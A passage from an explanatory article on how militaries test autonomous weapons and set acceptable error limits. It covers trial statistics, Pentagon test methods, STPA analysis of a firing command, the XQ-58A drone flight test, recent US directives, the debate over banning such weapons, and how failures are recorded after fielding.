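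Simulation can still reduce the number of real trials if it shows where to run them. Suppose the software makes mistakes in simulation only in fog, which affects 1 percent of engagements. About 3,000 flawless real trials in fog would show a failure rate below one in 1,000 there, and therefore below one in 100,000 engagements overall from this cause. That holds only if the 1 percent estimate is right and no other cause is missing from the simulation.

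A second sensor of a different kind is the closest equivalent to a fuze's second safety feature, but it helps less when the same objects confuse both sensors. Suppose a radar and a camera each mistake one non-target in 1,000 for a target, and the weapon fires only when both identify a target. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about one non-target in a million. But suppose 1 percent of non-targets are bulldozers and similar machines, and each sensor mistakes 9 percent of those for targets and only about one in 10,000 of everything else. Each sensor's overall error rate is still about one in 1,000, but both are wrong for about 81 non-targets in a million, even if their errors are independent within each group. Adding the second sensor cuts the error rate by a factor of about 12, which is well worth having, but the rate is still about 81 times what full independence would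 give.

Bayesian statistics can also reduce the number of trials needed, by taking prior evidence into account. Suppose experience with similar weapons makes an authority 90 percent sure that a new one fails once in a million trials, with a 10 percent chance that it fails once in 1,000. After 1,000 flawless trials, the chance that it has the higher failure rate falls to about 4 percent. The authority is now more than 95 percent confident that the weapon has the lower rate, after a third of the usual number of trials. A sceptic who started at 50 percent would still see a 27 percent chance of the higher rate.

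Even for the optimist, who is 96 percent sure after those trials that the weapon is very good, the expected failure rate is about 40 in a million, because most of it comes from the 4 percent chance that the weapon is very bad. A fuze maker who reuses a familiar mechanism has a strong case for starting out optimistic. The case is much weaker for a newly trained network, whose errors may differ from its predecessor's even if the two have the same average score.

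### The Pentagon's test methods

The fullest official American collection of methods is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025), which gives government test teams non-binding advice. The Department considers it impossible to test an AI model exhaustively before deployment. Most of the methods are better at finding failures than at measuring how often they occur.

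Boundary search uses statistical tools to find the conditions in which a simulated system's output changes rapidly. For the invented vehicle, the software might recognize a truck reliably at 400 metres but switch between "truck" and "tank" at 900 metres in rain. Testers can then concentrate live trials on those conditions. This is very useful for finding unintended targets, but the failures it finds are not a random sample, so 40 errors in 1,000 runs would not imply a 4 percent failure rate in use. To estimate that rate, testers have to weight each condition by how often the weapon will encounter it. The Department of Defense acknowledges that boundary search also needs sufficiently representative models.

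Failure-path testing examines the sequences of events that could lead to an error. Testers send invalid commands, cut the network, crash programs or fill the memory, then check whether the system recovers or fails safely. The method suits unintended operation and inadvertent firing, and it can support a claim about how often they happen. Suppose the radio link drops between the arm and fire messages once in 500 missions. If testers cause that fault 3,000 times without a launch, they can claim that it leads to a launch less than once in 1,000 times. Launches from this cause should then happen in fewer than one mission in 500,000.

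This gives software testers some of the fuze maker's advantage, because they can cause a rare fault as often as they like. But it covers only the faults they thought of, and the repetitions must vary, because sending the same bad message 3,000 times to a deterministic program amounts to one test. The Department of Defense recommends automating these tests and repeating them after code changes.

An assurance case collects the evidence into a structured argument. The top claim might be that the vehicle has fewer than one inadvertent firing per million missiles loaded. Engineers divide it into smaller claims about the ignition system, the software and the crew, and attach evidence to each. They also have to list and answer "defeaters", facts that would undermine a claim. A defeater for the claim about the crew might be that nobody checks the missile connectors before transport.

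An assurance case produces no new data, and the Department of Defense notes that overall confidence in one is hard to calculate. If an argument needs ten independent claims to be true, and reviewers are 95 percent sure of each, they should be only about 60 percent sure that all ten are true. A reader who sees "95 percent" beside each claim could easily believe the conclusion is equally certain. An assurance case is mainly useful because it shows reviewers which claims have little support.

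Task-based certification approves a system for one task at a time, much as an army qualifies a human operator. The invented vehicle might be approved to guard a fenced depot before it is approved to patrol a village. The Department of Defense advises withholding approval for any task without enough evidence of trustworthiness. Certifying by task makes a rate more meaningful, because testers know what the vehicle will be doing and can choose trials that resemble it. However, each task needs its own trials, so showing a rate below one in 1,000 for five tasks takes about 15,000 flawless trials. A single task, such as guarding a depot, can also involve very different conditions in a desert and a city. The Department warns that judging performance is partly subjective when a task involves complex decisions.

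Of these methods, only growth curves are designed to follow a rate over time. The Department suggests plotting major failures, minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions, then using statistics to predict when the system will be good enough. In this invented example, each quarter has 1,000 hours of testing.

| Quarter | Minor failures | Losses of control | Incorrect decisions | Total |
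|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 16 | 6 | 142 |
| 2 | 70 | 8 | 7 | 85 |
| 3 | 40 | 4 | 9 | 53 |
| 4 | 25 | 2 | 12 | 39 |

The total falls by almost three quarters, but incorrect decisions double. If some of those decisions are about targets, the weapon may be getting more dangerous, so each measure should have its own curve.

Losses of control halve every quarter. If that continued, the rate would fall below one per 100,000 hours after eight more quarters. But from the second of those quarters on, testers would expect less than one loss of control per quarter, so they would mostly see zeros and could not tell whether the trend was continuing. A growth curve can show steady progress while failures are common, but it cannot confirm a very low rate. Inadvertent firings should be too rare for a curve from the start, though testers could plot a more common precursor, such as arm messages sent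 without authority. The Department of Defense points out that most growth models also ignore changes in the environment.

### Better scores and worse weapons

The measures testers plot have to reflect how the weapon performs in use. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report on military AI testing from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that a system's technical measures may not correlate directly with its operational performance. It recommends that programme offices work with testers and operators to keep revising their main measures.

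The base rate of targets can differ between testing and use. Suppose testers score two versions of target-recognition software on 500 targets and 500 non-targets, and the army then uses each version where only 10 of 1,000 objects are targets.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95% | 99% |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 2% |
| Accuracy in the test | 97.3% | 98.5% |
| Wrong share of engagements in use | 34% | 67% |

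The new version is more accurate in the test but makes four times as many wrong engagements. The Department of Defense also recommends measuring precision, which is 100 percent minus the percentage of engagements that are wrong. In the test, precision would have fallen only from 99.5 to 98 percent, a slight warning of the problem.

CNAS is right that measures need revision as missions change. But a programme that can change its measures after seeing the results can usually find one it passes, so safety limits should stay fixed during a test, and any new measure should apply from the next test.

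### Analysing the command "fire"

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding ways a system could cause harm even if all its parts work. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes how to use it on real projects. The method has four steps, which are easiest to follow for a single command.

In the first step, the analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as the death of a civilian, and the hazards that could lead to them. For the invented vehicle, one hazard is a launch without current authority. In the second step, they draw the control structure: the commander directs the operator, the operator approves targets, the software sends commands to the launcher, and reports and video go back up the chain.

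In the third step, they ask how each command could be unsafe. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives four possibilities and a template for turning each into a constraint. The table applies them to the command "fire". A missile launch has no duration, so the last row assumes the vehicle also has a machine gun.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example | Constraint on the software |
|---|---|---|
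| Not given | The vehicle does not fire at an approved drone that is diving at its own troops | Fire when an approved target threatens protected troops |
| Given | The vehicle fires after the operator has withdrawn approval | Do not fire without current approval |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The vehicle fires 40 seconds after approval, when a bus has driven in front of the target | Fire within 5 seconds of approval or ask again |
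| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The machine gun keeps firing after the enemy has surrendered | Stop within half a second of a ceasefire command |

The fourth step is to work out why each unsafe command might happen. Suppose the operator withdraws approval, but the message is lost in a short radio gap. The operator's screen shows "cancelled" because it displays the last command sent, whether or not the vehicle received it. The vehicle's software still has a record of the approval, so the vehicle fires, although the radio, screen and software all met their specifications.

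*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a drone is landing with little fuel and its software and operator each act sensibly on the information available to them. The software infers from the drone's sideways motion at altitude that the crosswind is too strong, and aborts the landing. The operator has heard that the wind on the ground is fine and expects the drone to land, so the command to force a landing comes late.

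The Department of Defense notes that STPA does not produce a probability. Its scenarios can still be a starting point for estimating one. Suppose operators withdraw approval in one mission in 50, and the message withdrawing it is lost in one of every 200 such cases. The vehicle would then miss a withdrawal once in 10,000 missions. An army can count both events in its logs without waiting for a launch. Failure-path testing can then measure how often the vehicle fires when the message is lost.

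### The XQ-58A flight test

In July 2023, the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron flew an XQ-58A, an uncrewed aircraft, under the control of neural networks. According to Bowers and Thomas, this was the first flight test in which machine-learning agents flew a drone in the largest US size class. The agents set the aircraft's roll rate, throttle and vertical acceleration. Developers had trained them in simulation by deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. The aircraft and the agents came from separate programmes.

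The aircraft already had several layers of protection. Its flight computer clipped the agent's commands to fixed limits and switched the agent off if speed or altitude went out of bounds. The agent could also disable itself, and a remote pilot could disable it at any time. The project had completed its normal airworthiness and safety reviews before the team began STPA.

The team held three sessions of four, five and two days, the first two of which included training. They treated the AI as a black box that could do anything at any time, and asked whether the protections around it would be enough. This approach is sensible when nobody can explain the network's decisions, because it doesn't require predicting them.

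The command limiters checked each command separately, so they could not stop a dangerous combination of individually acceptable commands. They also ignored earlier commands, so the agent could have rocked the aircraft back and forth with growing force. The testers could not easily change the limits that triggered automatic shut-off, so they could not check that it worked without taking the aircraft to its real limits.

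The remote pilot's display had a different fault. It could show that "autonomy mode" was on when the agent was not flying. The abstract of the original 2023 paper, reproduced in MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, describes scenarios in which confusion over who was in control could have been catastrophic. A scripted manoeuvre for returning control safely to the human pilot also introduced risks.

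The Department of Defense reports a total of 50 additional safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. That is strong evidence that the earlier reviews had missed important problems, but it doesn't show how likely any of the 50 was to cause an accident, or how many remained. A second, independent team could help estimate how many remained. If it found 40 issues, 25 of them already on the first team's list, the estimated total would be about 50 × 40 ÷ 25 = 80. The two teams would have found 65, leaving about 15. That estimate is probably too low, because both teams will tend to find the most obvious issues.

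Changes to procedures are also among the weakest remedies under MIL-STD-882E. They protected this flight test but may do little for crews who fly the aircraft later under different procedures. Bowers and Thomas acknowledge that some issues needed "band-aids" because the design was already fixed, and recommend doing STPA during design. A team analysing an armed vehicle should do the same, since the way a launcher checks for approval is much easier to change before the launcher is built.

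### After an update or a move

Strictly, test results apply only to the software version tested. If an army needs 3,000 flawless trials and can run 100 a day, each version takes a month to test. If the manufacturer updated the software every month, the results would be out of date as soon as they were complete.

Some evidence remains valid after a software update. A fuze whose safety does not depend on software is as safe as before. The Department of Defense also recommends code isolation, which separates critical software from other code so that changes to the other code need less testing. A new map display should not require 3,000 new firing trials if it cannot affect the launcher. Code isolation does not help with a retrained target-recognition network, because teaching the network to recognize school buses may change how it classifies ambulances.

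Testers can, however, compare the two versions on pictures that nobody has labelled. Suppose the old version's error rate was shown to be below one in 1,000, and the two versions agree on all but 60 of 300,000 new pictures. People need to examine only those 60 to find out which version was right. If the new version was right on all 60, its error rate on such pictures should be no higher than the old one's. The comparison does not reveal errors that both versions make, and it applies only to the conditions shown in the pictures.

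Moving to a new region can invalidate test evidence even if the software stays the same. Suppose a vehicle completed 3,000 trials without a failure, 150 of them in snow. The full set supports a failure rate below 0.1 percent for the same mix of weather. Only the 150 snow trials are directly relevant to a winter campaign, and they support a failure rate below 2 percent.

The Department of Defense's 2023 weapons directive covers both kinds of change. After initial operational testing, testers must test any further changes to a system to ensure that they have not degraded critical safety features. They should use automated tools, including simulation, whenever feasible, and identify any new operating states. Each new or revised state gets additional tests, as directed by the Pentagon's operational test director. A change in how the system can move between states may require new operational testing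 of the whole system.

The military service that owns the weapon must also monitor for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. This applies even if the software has not changed, so the move to a snowy region should trigger a review of the evidence. Monitoring is harder if the service does not know which components use AI. CNAS recommends that contracts require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI techniques that raise new safety or maintenance concerns. Otherwise a supplier could replace a network inside a sensor, and the testers might treat the change as a routine update.

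If a weapon originally needed a senior review, the Department requires another when its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The Department sets no numerical threshold for "substantially". A narrow approval, for example for use against tanks in open desert, would make it much easier to tell when a weapon needs another review.

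The directive also requires evidence, before a weapon is fielded, that it can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, but every quick correction creates a version with little test history. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The weapon must still be tested, but senior officials no longer have to verify the testing before troops use it.

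## Who sets the acceptable limit, and what has been published

Testers can show that a weapon meets a limit only after somebody has set one. In its 2023 weapons directive, the Department of Defense asks programmes to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not to the lowest possible level.

That wording applies only to unintended engagements. Limits for an uncommanded turret swing or an accidental launch into an empty range have to come from the risk matrix in MIL-STD-882E and from the fuze and ignition standards.

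What is acceptable depends on the mission. Let B be the average number of lives that a correct engagement saves, and C the average number that a wrong one costs. If p is the chance that the target is wrong, firing saves more lives than it costs when:

p < B ÷ (B + C)

A single limit on the chance of hitting the wrong target would probably be too strict for a ship defending itself against missiles or too loose for a vehicle attacking trucks in a town. The ship's crew might save 20 people by shooting down a missile, and kill two if the target is a friendly jet. On average, firing then saves more lives than it takes as long as the chance of error is below 91 percent. The vehicle might save 0.1 lives for each enemy truck it destroys, and kill four people if the truck is an ambulance, which puts the break-even point at 2.4 percent. No navy would tolerate a 91 percent chance of error, because pilots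 would refuse to fly near its ships, and the crew could often take a second look before firing. The calculation also ignores the law of war and gives soldiers and civilians equal weight.

### Who is responsible for the number

The Department's under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing "standards and evaluation metrics" and must pay particular attention to unintended engagements. The same official oversees research priorities, including "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". This could mean that the office must ensure that thresholds exist, or only that researchers are working on them. "Minimum" is also an odd word to apply to risk, because a limit on risk is presumably a maximum.

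The under secretary must also oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI elements of these weapons. For AI, the under secretary must help write testable requirements for the Department's ethical principles, such as traceability and reliability. The directive is therefore vaguest about the AI elements, which are the most likely to pick a wrong target, as when a classifier mistakes an ambulance for a truck.

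No numerical threshold for unintended engagements appears to be public as of December 2026. Neither the 2023 directive nor the 2021 safety precepts contain one. The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" but doesn't give a percentage. The White House's June 2026 order on military AI defines reliability as performing as required, "without failure, under given conditions", which doesn't set a measurable limit either.

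Secret thresholds may exist. The White House required a classified annex to the June order and asked for standard test methods "at appropriate classification levels". Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy who knew the exact conditions in which a weapon stops relying on its own classifier could try to create them. Publishing a limit on outcomes would reveal much less. The fuze limits, for example, are public, and knowing them does not help anyone set off a fuze.

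### The senior reviews and the safety boards

Unless it is exempt, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. The under secretary for research and engineering, who oversees the metrics, therefore has no vote on fielding, although that office has staff on the working group that supports both reviews. The Pentagon's operational test office is also in the working group but has no vote in either review.

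In the first review, the officials look at the design and the test plans. In the second, they look at test results, training and operator controls. The requirement to account for risks to non-targets applies only to the first review. Before fielding, the officials must verify that testers assessed performance under realistic conditions, to a standard that reflects the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. The Department does not require anyone to show them a false-positive rate.

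The armed services have separate specialist boards that review weapons, autonomous or not, for safety. These include the Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, the Air Force's Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board and the Army's fuze safety board. They concentrate on dangers to the people who store, carry and launch a weapon. The table shows roughly where each event is examined most closely.

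| Event | System safety work under MIL-STD-882E | Service safety boards | First senior review | Second senior review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended system operation | Main check: risk matrix and software index | If the weapon or its explosives are involved | Whether the design limits failures | Whether safety features and off switches are in place |
| Inadvertent firing | Rated as a hazard | Main check: fuze, ignition and firing controls | Only as one kind of failure | Only as one kind of failure |
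| Unintended target | Only if the programme lists it as a hazard | Mostly friendly forces near the launcher | Main check: risks to non-targets | Realistic testing, operator training and legal review |

The Department exempts many weapons from the senior reviews, including semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a base, a crewed vehicle or a ship against sudden or massed attack, provided that they target equipment and not people. The other exemptions cover operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Before development and again before fielding, programmes must document why a weapon is exempt. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing and legal review.

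A Patriot battery guarding a base would probably be exempt, because it defends people against attacks that leave little time to react, and its targets are aircraft and missiles. The reason for the exemption is that armies have used such defences for decades. Long experience with a type of weapon is a weak reason to review it less, though, because two of the best-documented unintended engagements involved Patriots.

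Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the added design and review requirements but criticized the Department for still allowing waivers of the senior reviews and for leaving key terms ambiguous.

It is unclear whether any weapon has gone through a senior review. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had been required to. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or the Pentagon had waived the review for those that did, and the public record does not show which. Lawfare later found no evidence that this had changed. It also noted that many people, including some inside the Pentagon, wrongly believe the directive bans certain weapons. The directive may have made weapons safer even without any reviews if developers avoided them by keeping an operator in charge of target selection, but it may have done very little if the Pentagon granted waivers.

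### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the White House have ordered much faster adoption of autonomous weapons, but several of the changes that matter most to safety review were still unfinished in December 2026.

| Change | What officials ordered or proposed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons directive | Update by 3 September 2026, then a yearly review | No update appears to be public |
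| Standard AI test methods | Submission by 3 October 2026 | None appears to be public |
| Office for unmanned systems | One portfolio manager for offensive and defensive systems | Created in June 2026 |
| Counter-drone approvals | Reviewers must treat delay as a risk | Issued in September, corrected in November |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | First operational capability by 1 October 2027 | Planned; needs action by Congress |
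| Operational test office | Staff cut ordered in 2025; budget cut of two thirds proposed in 2026 | Budget cut is a proposal |
| Senate rules on autonomous weapons | Committee draft in June 2026 | Not law |

In the June order, the White House told agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also to maintain rigorous testing. Agencies can do both if they cut duplicate forms, but not if they cut the 3,000 trials that a safety claim needs. The order also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This should prevent a supplier from quietly replacing a tested network with an untested one. But a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault could not switch the weapon off on its own, so the military would need a way to receive its warning and act on it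 quickly.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the order places accountability for AI within the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. The people who set the acceptable error rate will therefore often be the people who want to use the weapon.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth in a letter that a rushed update could weaken testing and lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into attacking civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would restrict American bases or flights. Ordinary failure rates measured in tests miss this danger because they are based on the assumption that the causes of failure turn up by chance, and this enemy would be looking for them. None of the letter's six questions was about what error rate the Pentagon would accept.

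The cuts to the operational test office matter because it sets standards for realistic testing and for the data that programmes collect after fielding. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 46 government staff, about half its previous size. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the proposed two-thirds cut to its budget. A smaller office can still write good standards, but it will have fewer people to check that a weapon's 3,000 trials included snow, jamming and civilian vehicles such as school buses.

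### Counter-drone weapons and the cost of delay

In a directive of 28 September 2026, Hegseth told reviewers to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks, according to Vincent (2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Under the corrected version of 5 November, officials must record every delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

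Delay carries a risk, since a base that waits six months for a weapon is unprotected during that time. But if the task force recorded only this risk, reviewers would have an incentive to skip useful tests. Suppose they receive 100 requests, four of them for weapons with a serious hidden fault, and a two-week test would find three of the four faults. Running the test would add 100 delays to the reviewers' record, while skipping it would add none but let three more faulty weapons reach the troops. The task force should therefore also record the faults that reviewers catch and the accidents that follow hasty approvals.

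For many counter-drone weapons, the ordinary safety review is the main one. For example, an operator-supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking a base is exempt from the senior reviews, so there may be no later stage to catch a fault that the ordinary review misses.

Hegseth also made the task force a repository for "common hazard assessments" and approved safety measures. This could spare each service from repeating the same analysis and spread lessons quickly. But an error in a shared assessment, such as the conclusion that a weapon could not mistake a light aircraft for a drone, could be repeated in every review that relied on it.

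The corrected memo omits an earlier line that said a deputy general counsel would help coordinate a "fielding review". The deletion does not abolish the review, but it makes it less clear who arranges one. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser.

### New organizations and the question of who signs

Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Hegseth had created the office for unmanned systems by memo. The Autonomous Warfare Command is further from being established. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026, and its planners set deadlines on 30 November, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A new command of this kind needs a law. The planners wrote that if Congress does not pass one, the defense secretary "can delegate available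 authorities as necessary".

It is unclear who would accept a weapon's remaining risk at either of the new organizations. Under MIL-STD-882E, the top buying official of a service decides whether to accept a High risk, but neither organization is a service. The weapons directive already gives the US Special Operations Command the same duties as the services for designing, testing and monitoring autonomous weapons, and an updated directive could do the same for the new command. Until someone assigns responsibility for the risk in writing, two officials on a programme could each believe that the other has accepted it, much like the two teams on the Forrestal.

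Congress may also write some of the rules itself. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would turn the directive's review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision and intervention, have a fail-safe way to return to manual control, and record how they select targets. These requirements would not limit how often the features may fail. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the whole bill, based on its own version and the one the House passed in July. The committee did not mention autonomous weapons in its announcement.

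### How safe is safe enough

The best argument for a fixed numerical limit, like the one for fuzes, is that nobody can quietly relax it after seeing the results or because a war has started. Fuze engineers hold this view in their own field, and the Department's mention of "minimum thresholds" suggests that it accepts the idea for autonomous weapons too.

The main objection is that much of a fuze's risk comes from the fuze itself, while a target-identification error rate depends heavily on where the weapon is used. With the same software and the same false-positive rate, 2 percent of engagements can be wrong in one valley and 68 percent in another. An authority could instead limit the share of engagements that are wrong, and approve each mission only if its mix of targets and non-targets keeps the weapon under that limit.

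A second standard is that the weapon should do no worse than trained people on the same task. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could eventually do better, because they need not fire out of fear or anger and can be put at more risk before shooting. If a machine would kill half as many civilians as the soldiers it replaces, refusing to use it because it is imperfect would lead to more civilian deaths. People make enough targeting errors that this argument deserves serious consideration.

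The human error rate is hard to measure. Suppose trained crews make two wrong engagements in 100 realistic trials. Their true rate could be anywhere from about 0.24 to 7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Testers would need about 42 trials without a wrong engagement to show that software is below 7 percent, and about 1,250 to show that it is below 0.24 percent. A manufacturer would prefer the 7 percent limit, and a critic would prefer the 0.24 percent limit. Narrowing the range would take far more trials of human crews, which armies rarely run.

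A comparison with human crews also depends on which crews are chosen. About 18 percent of the objects that Patriot crews shot down in 2003 were friendly aircraft, so matching their performance would be a poor standard. A fair comparison would use well-trained crews with the same sensors, time to decide and freedom to hold fire as the autonomous weapon.

A weapon with a lower error rate can also cause more deaths if it makes fighting easier. If crews make 500 engagements and 2 percent are wrong, they hit 10 wrong targets. A machine with a 1 percent error rate that makes 2,000 engagements hits 20. This standard therefore needs a limit on the total number of errors as well as on the error rate.

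Others hold that it is unacceptable to let machines decide to kill, whatever their error rate. In 2019, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called machines with the power to take lives without human involvement "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant". Human Rights Watch and many other campaigners want a treaty banning weapons that operate without meaningful human control. Their best argument is that killing a person requires someone who understands what a death means and can answer for the decision. The argument applies even to a program that identified every enemy soldier perfectly, because the program would still treat each one as an object that matched a description.

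The usual reply is that the people killed and their families have more reason to care whether the attack happened than who or what decided on it. If the machine kills fewer civilians, a ban means accepting some deaths for the sake of a principle. Supporters of a ban can answer that societies already do this, for example by forbidding torture even where it might save lives. The two sides disagree about whether the wrong lies in the outcome or in the way of killing, and testing cannot resolve that. In practice the disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because many supporters of a ban are mainly concerned with weapons that target people and would allow a ship to shoot down missiles automatically.

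The third view also calls for different measurements in place of a false-positive rate. An inspector would want to know what share of engagements a person deliberately approved, what that person could see, and how long before the shot they approved it.

For unintended operation and inadvertent firing, a fixed limit is the best of the three standards, because no rate of these events is desirable and the mix of targets does not affect them. For unintended targets, matching good human crews is a reasonable minimum, but there should also be an absolute cap on the number of people a single fault could kill before someone stops the weapon.

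### British and UN approaches

British safety law requires employers, including the armed forces, to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". Even if a risk is already within the acceptable limit, they must add a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive has published figures for this rule. A worker should not normally face more than a one in 1,000 chance per year of being killed by the job, and a member of the public no more than one in 10,000. Below about one in a million, regulators generally ask for little further reduction in risk.

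The turret hazard in the earlier example killed one person per 5,000 missions. A fleet that carries out 500 missions a year would expect 0.1 deaths a year. If 200 soldiers share the risk equally, each has a one in 2,000 chance of being killed each year, which is within the British limit for workers. But an interlock that prevented 99 percent of these deaths would save about one life in ten years. Britain usually values preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so the interlock would be well worth fitting if it cost £500,000. The same interlock did not change the hazard's rating in the American matrix.

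These British limits are measurable, but they were designed for accidents to workers and the public, not for foreign civilians whom a weapon mistakes for enemies.

The UN's work on autonomous weapons covers those civilians but sets no numerical limits. In 2019, the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed 11 guiding principles, including one that risk assessment should be part of designing, testing and deploying any new weapon. In the 2025 drafts of a more detailed "rolling text", negotiators in Geneva called for human judgement and control suited to the context, and for limits on a weapon's targets, duration, area and scale of operation. Such limits can reduce wrong engagements considerably. But the drafts did not specify a maximum area or duration, so two states could both comply with very different weapons.

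### Who records what after fielding

The Department of Defense requires the services to monitor their fielded weapons, but its directive does not require them to count the three kinds of event separately or to publish the counts. The records are spread among several organizations.

| Event | Who would normally record it | What the public can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended system operation | The unit and programme; the service's safety centre if the harm is serious | Totals for serious accidents |
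| Inadvertent firing | The same, plus the relevant safety board if a fuze or ignition system failed | Little, unless the weapon lands somewhere conspicuous |
| Unintended target | The chain of command, through a friendly-fire or civilian-harm investigation | Some casualty figures, and sometimes an edited investigation |

The services classify accidents mainly by injury and cost, so a turret that swings without a command and hits nobody is unlikely to appear in any published figure. Since 2018, Congress has required the Pentagon to report each year on civilians killed or injured in its operations. Those reports are organized by operation, so they are of little use for comparing versions of a weapon's software.

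The Senate committee's draft would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses would be especially useful because wrong engagements are too rare to estimate their rate precisely. If an army has one wrong engagement in a year, the expected yearly number could be anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6. If it records 20 near misses in the same year, the expected number of near misses is between about 12 and 31, so a doubling would be much easier to notice.

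The draft's three categories could still leave out some of the worst cases. When the hypothetical vehicle attacked a bulldozer that met the preset criteria for tanks, no part failed and the software did what its programmers intended, so the person entering the data might reasonably decide there was nothing to report. A category for engagements the commander would not have wanted would cover such cases, and the target-selection records the draft requires would give investigators the evidence to apply it.

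Civil aviation has a model for making such data public. NASA collects confidential reports of incidents and near misses, removes identifying details and puts many of them in a public database. Combat records need more protection, but an army could publish yearly counts of the three events, along with the number of missiles loaded, hours powered and engagements made, without revealing where a weapon was or how it recognizes a target.
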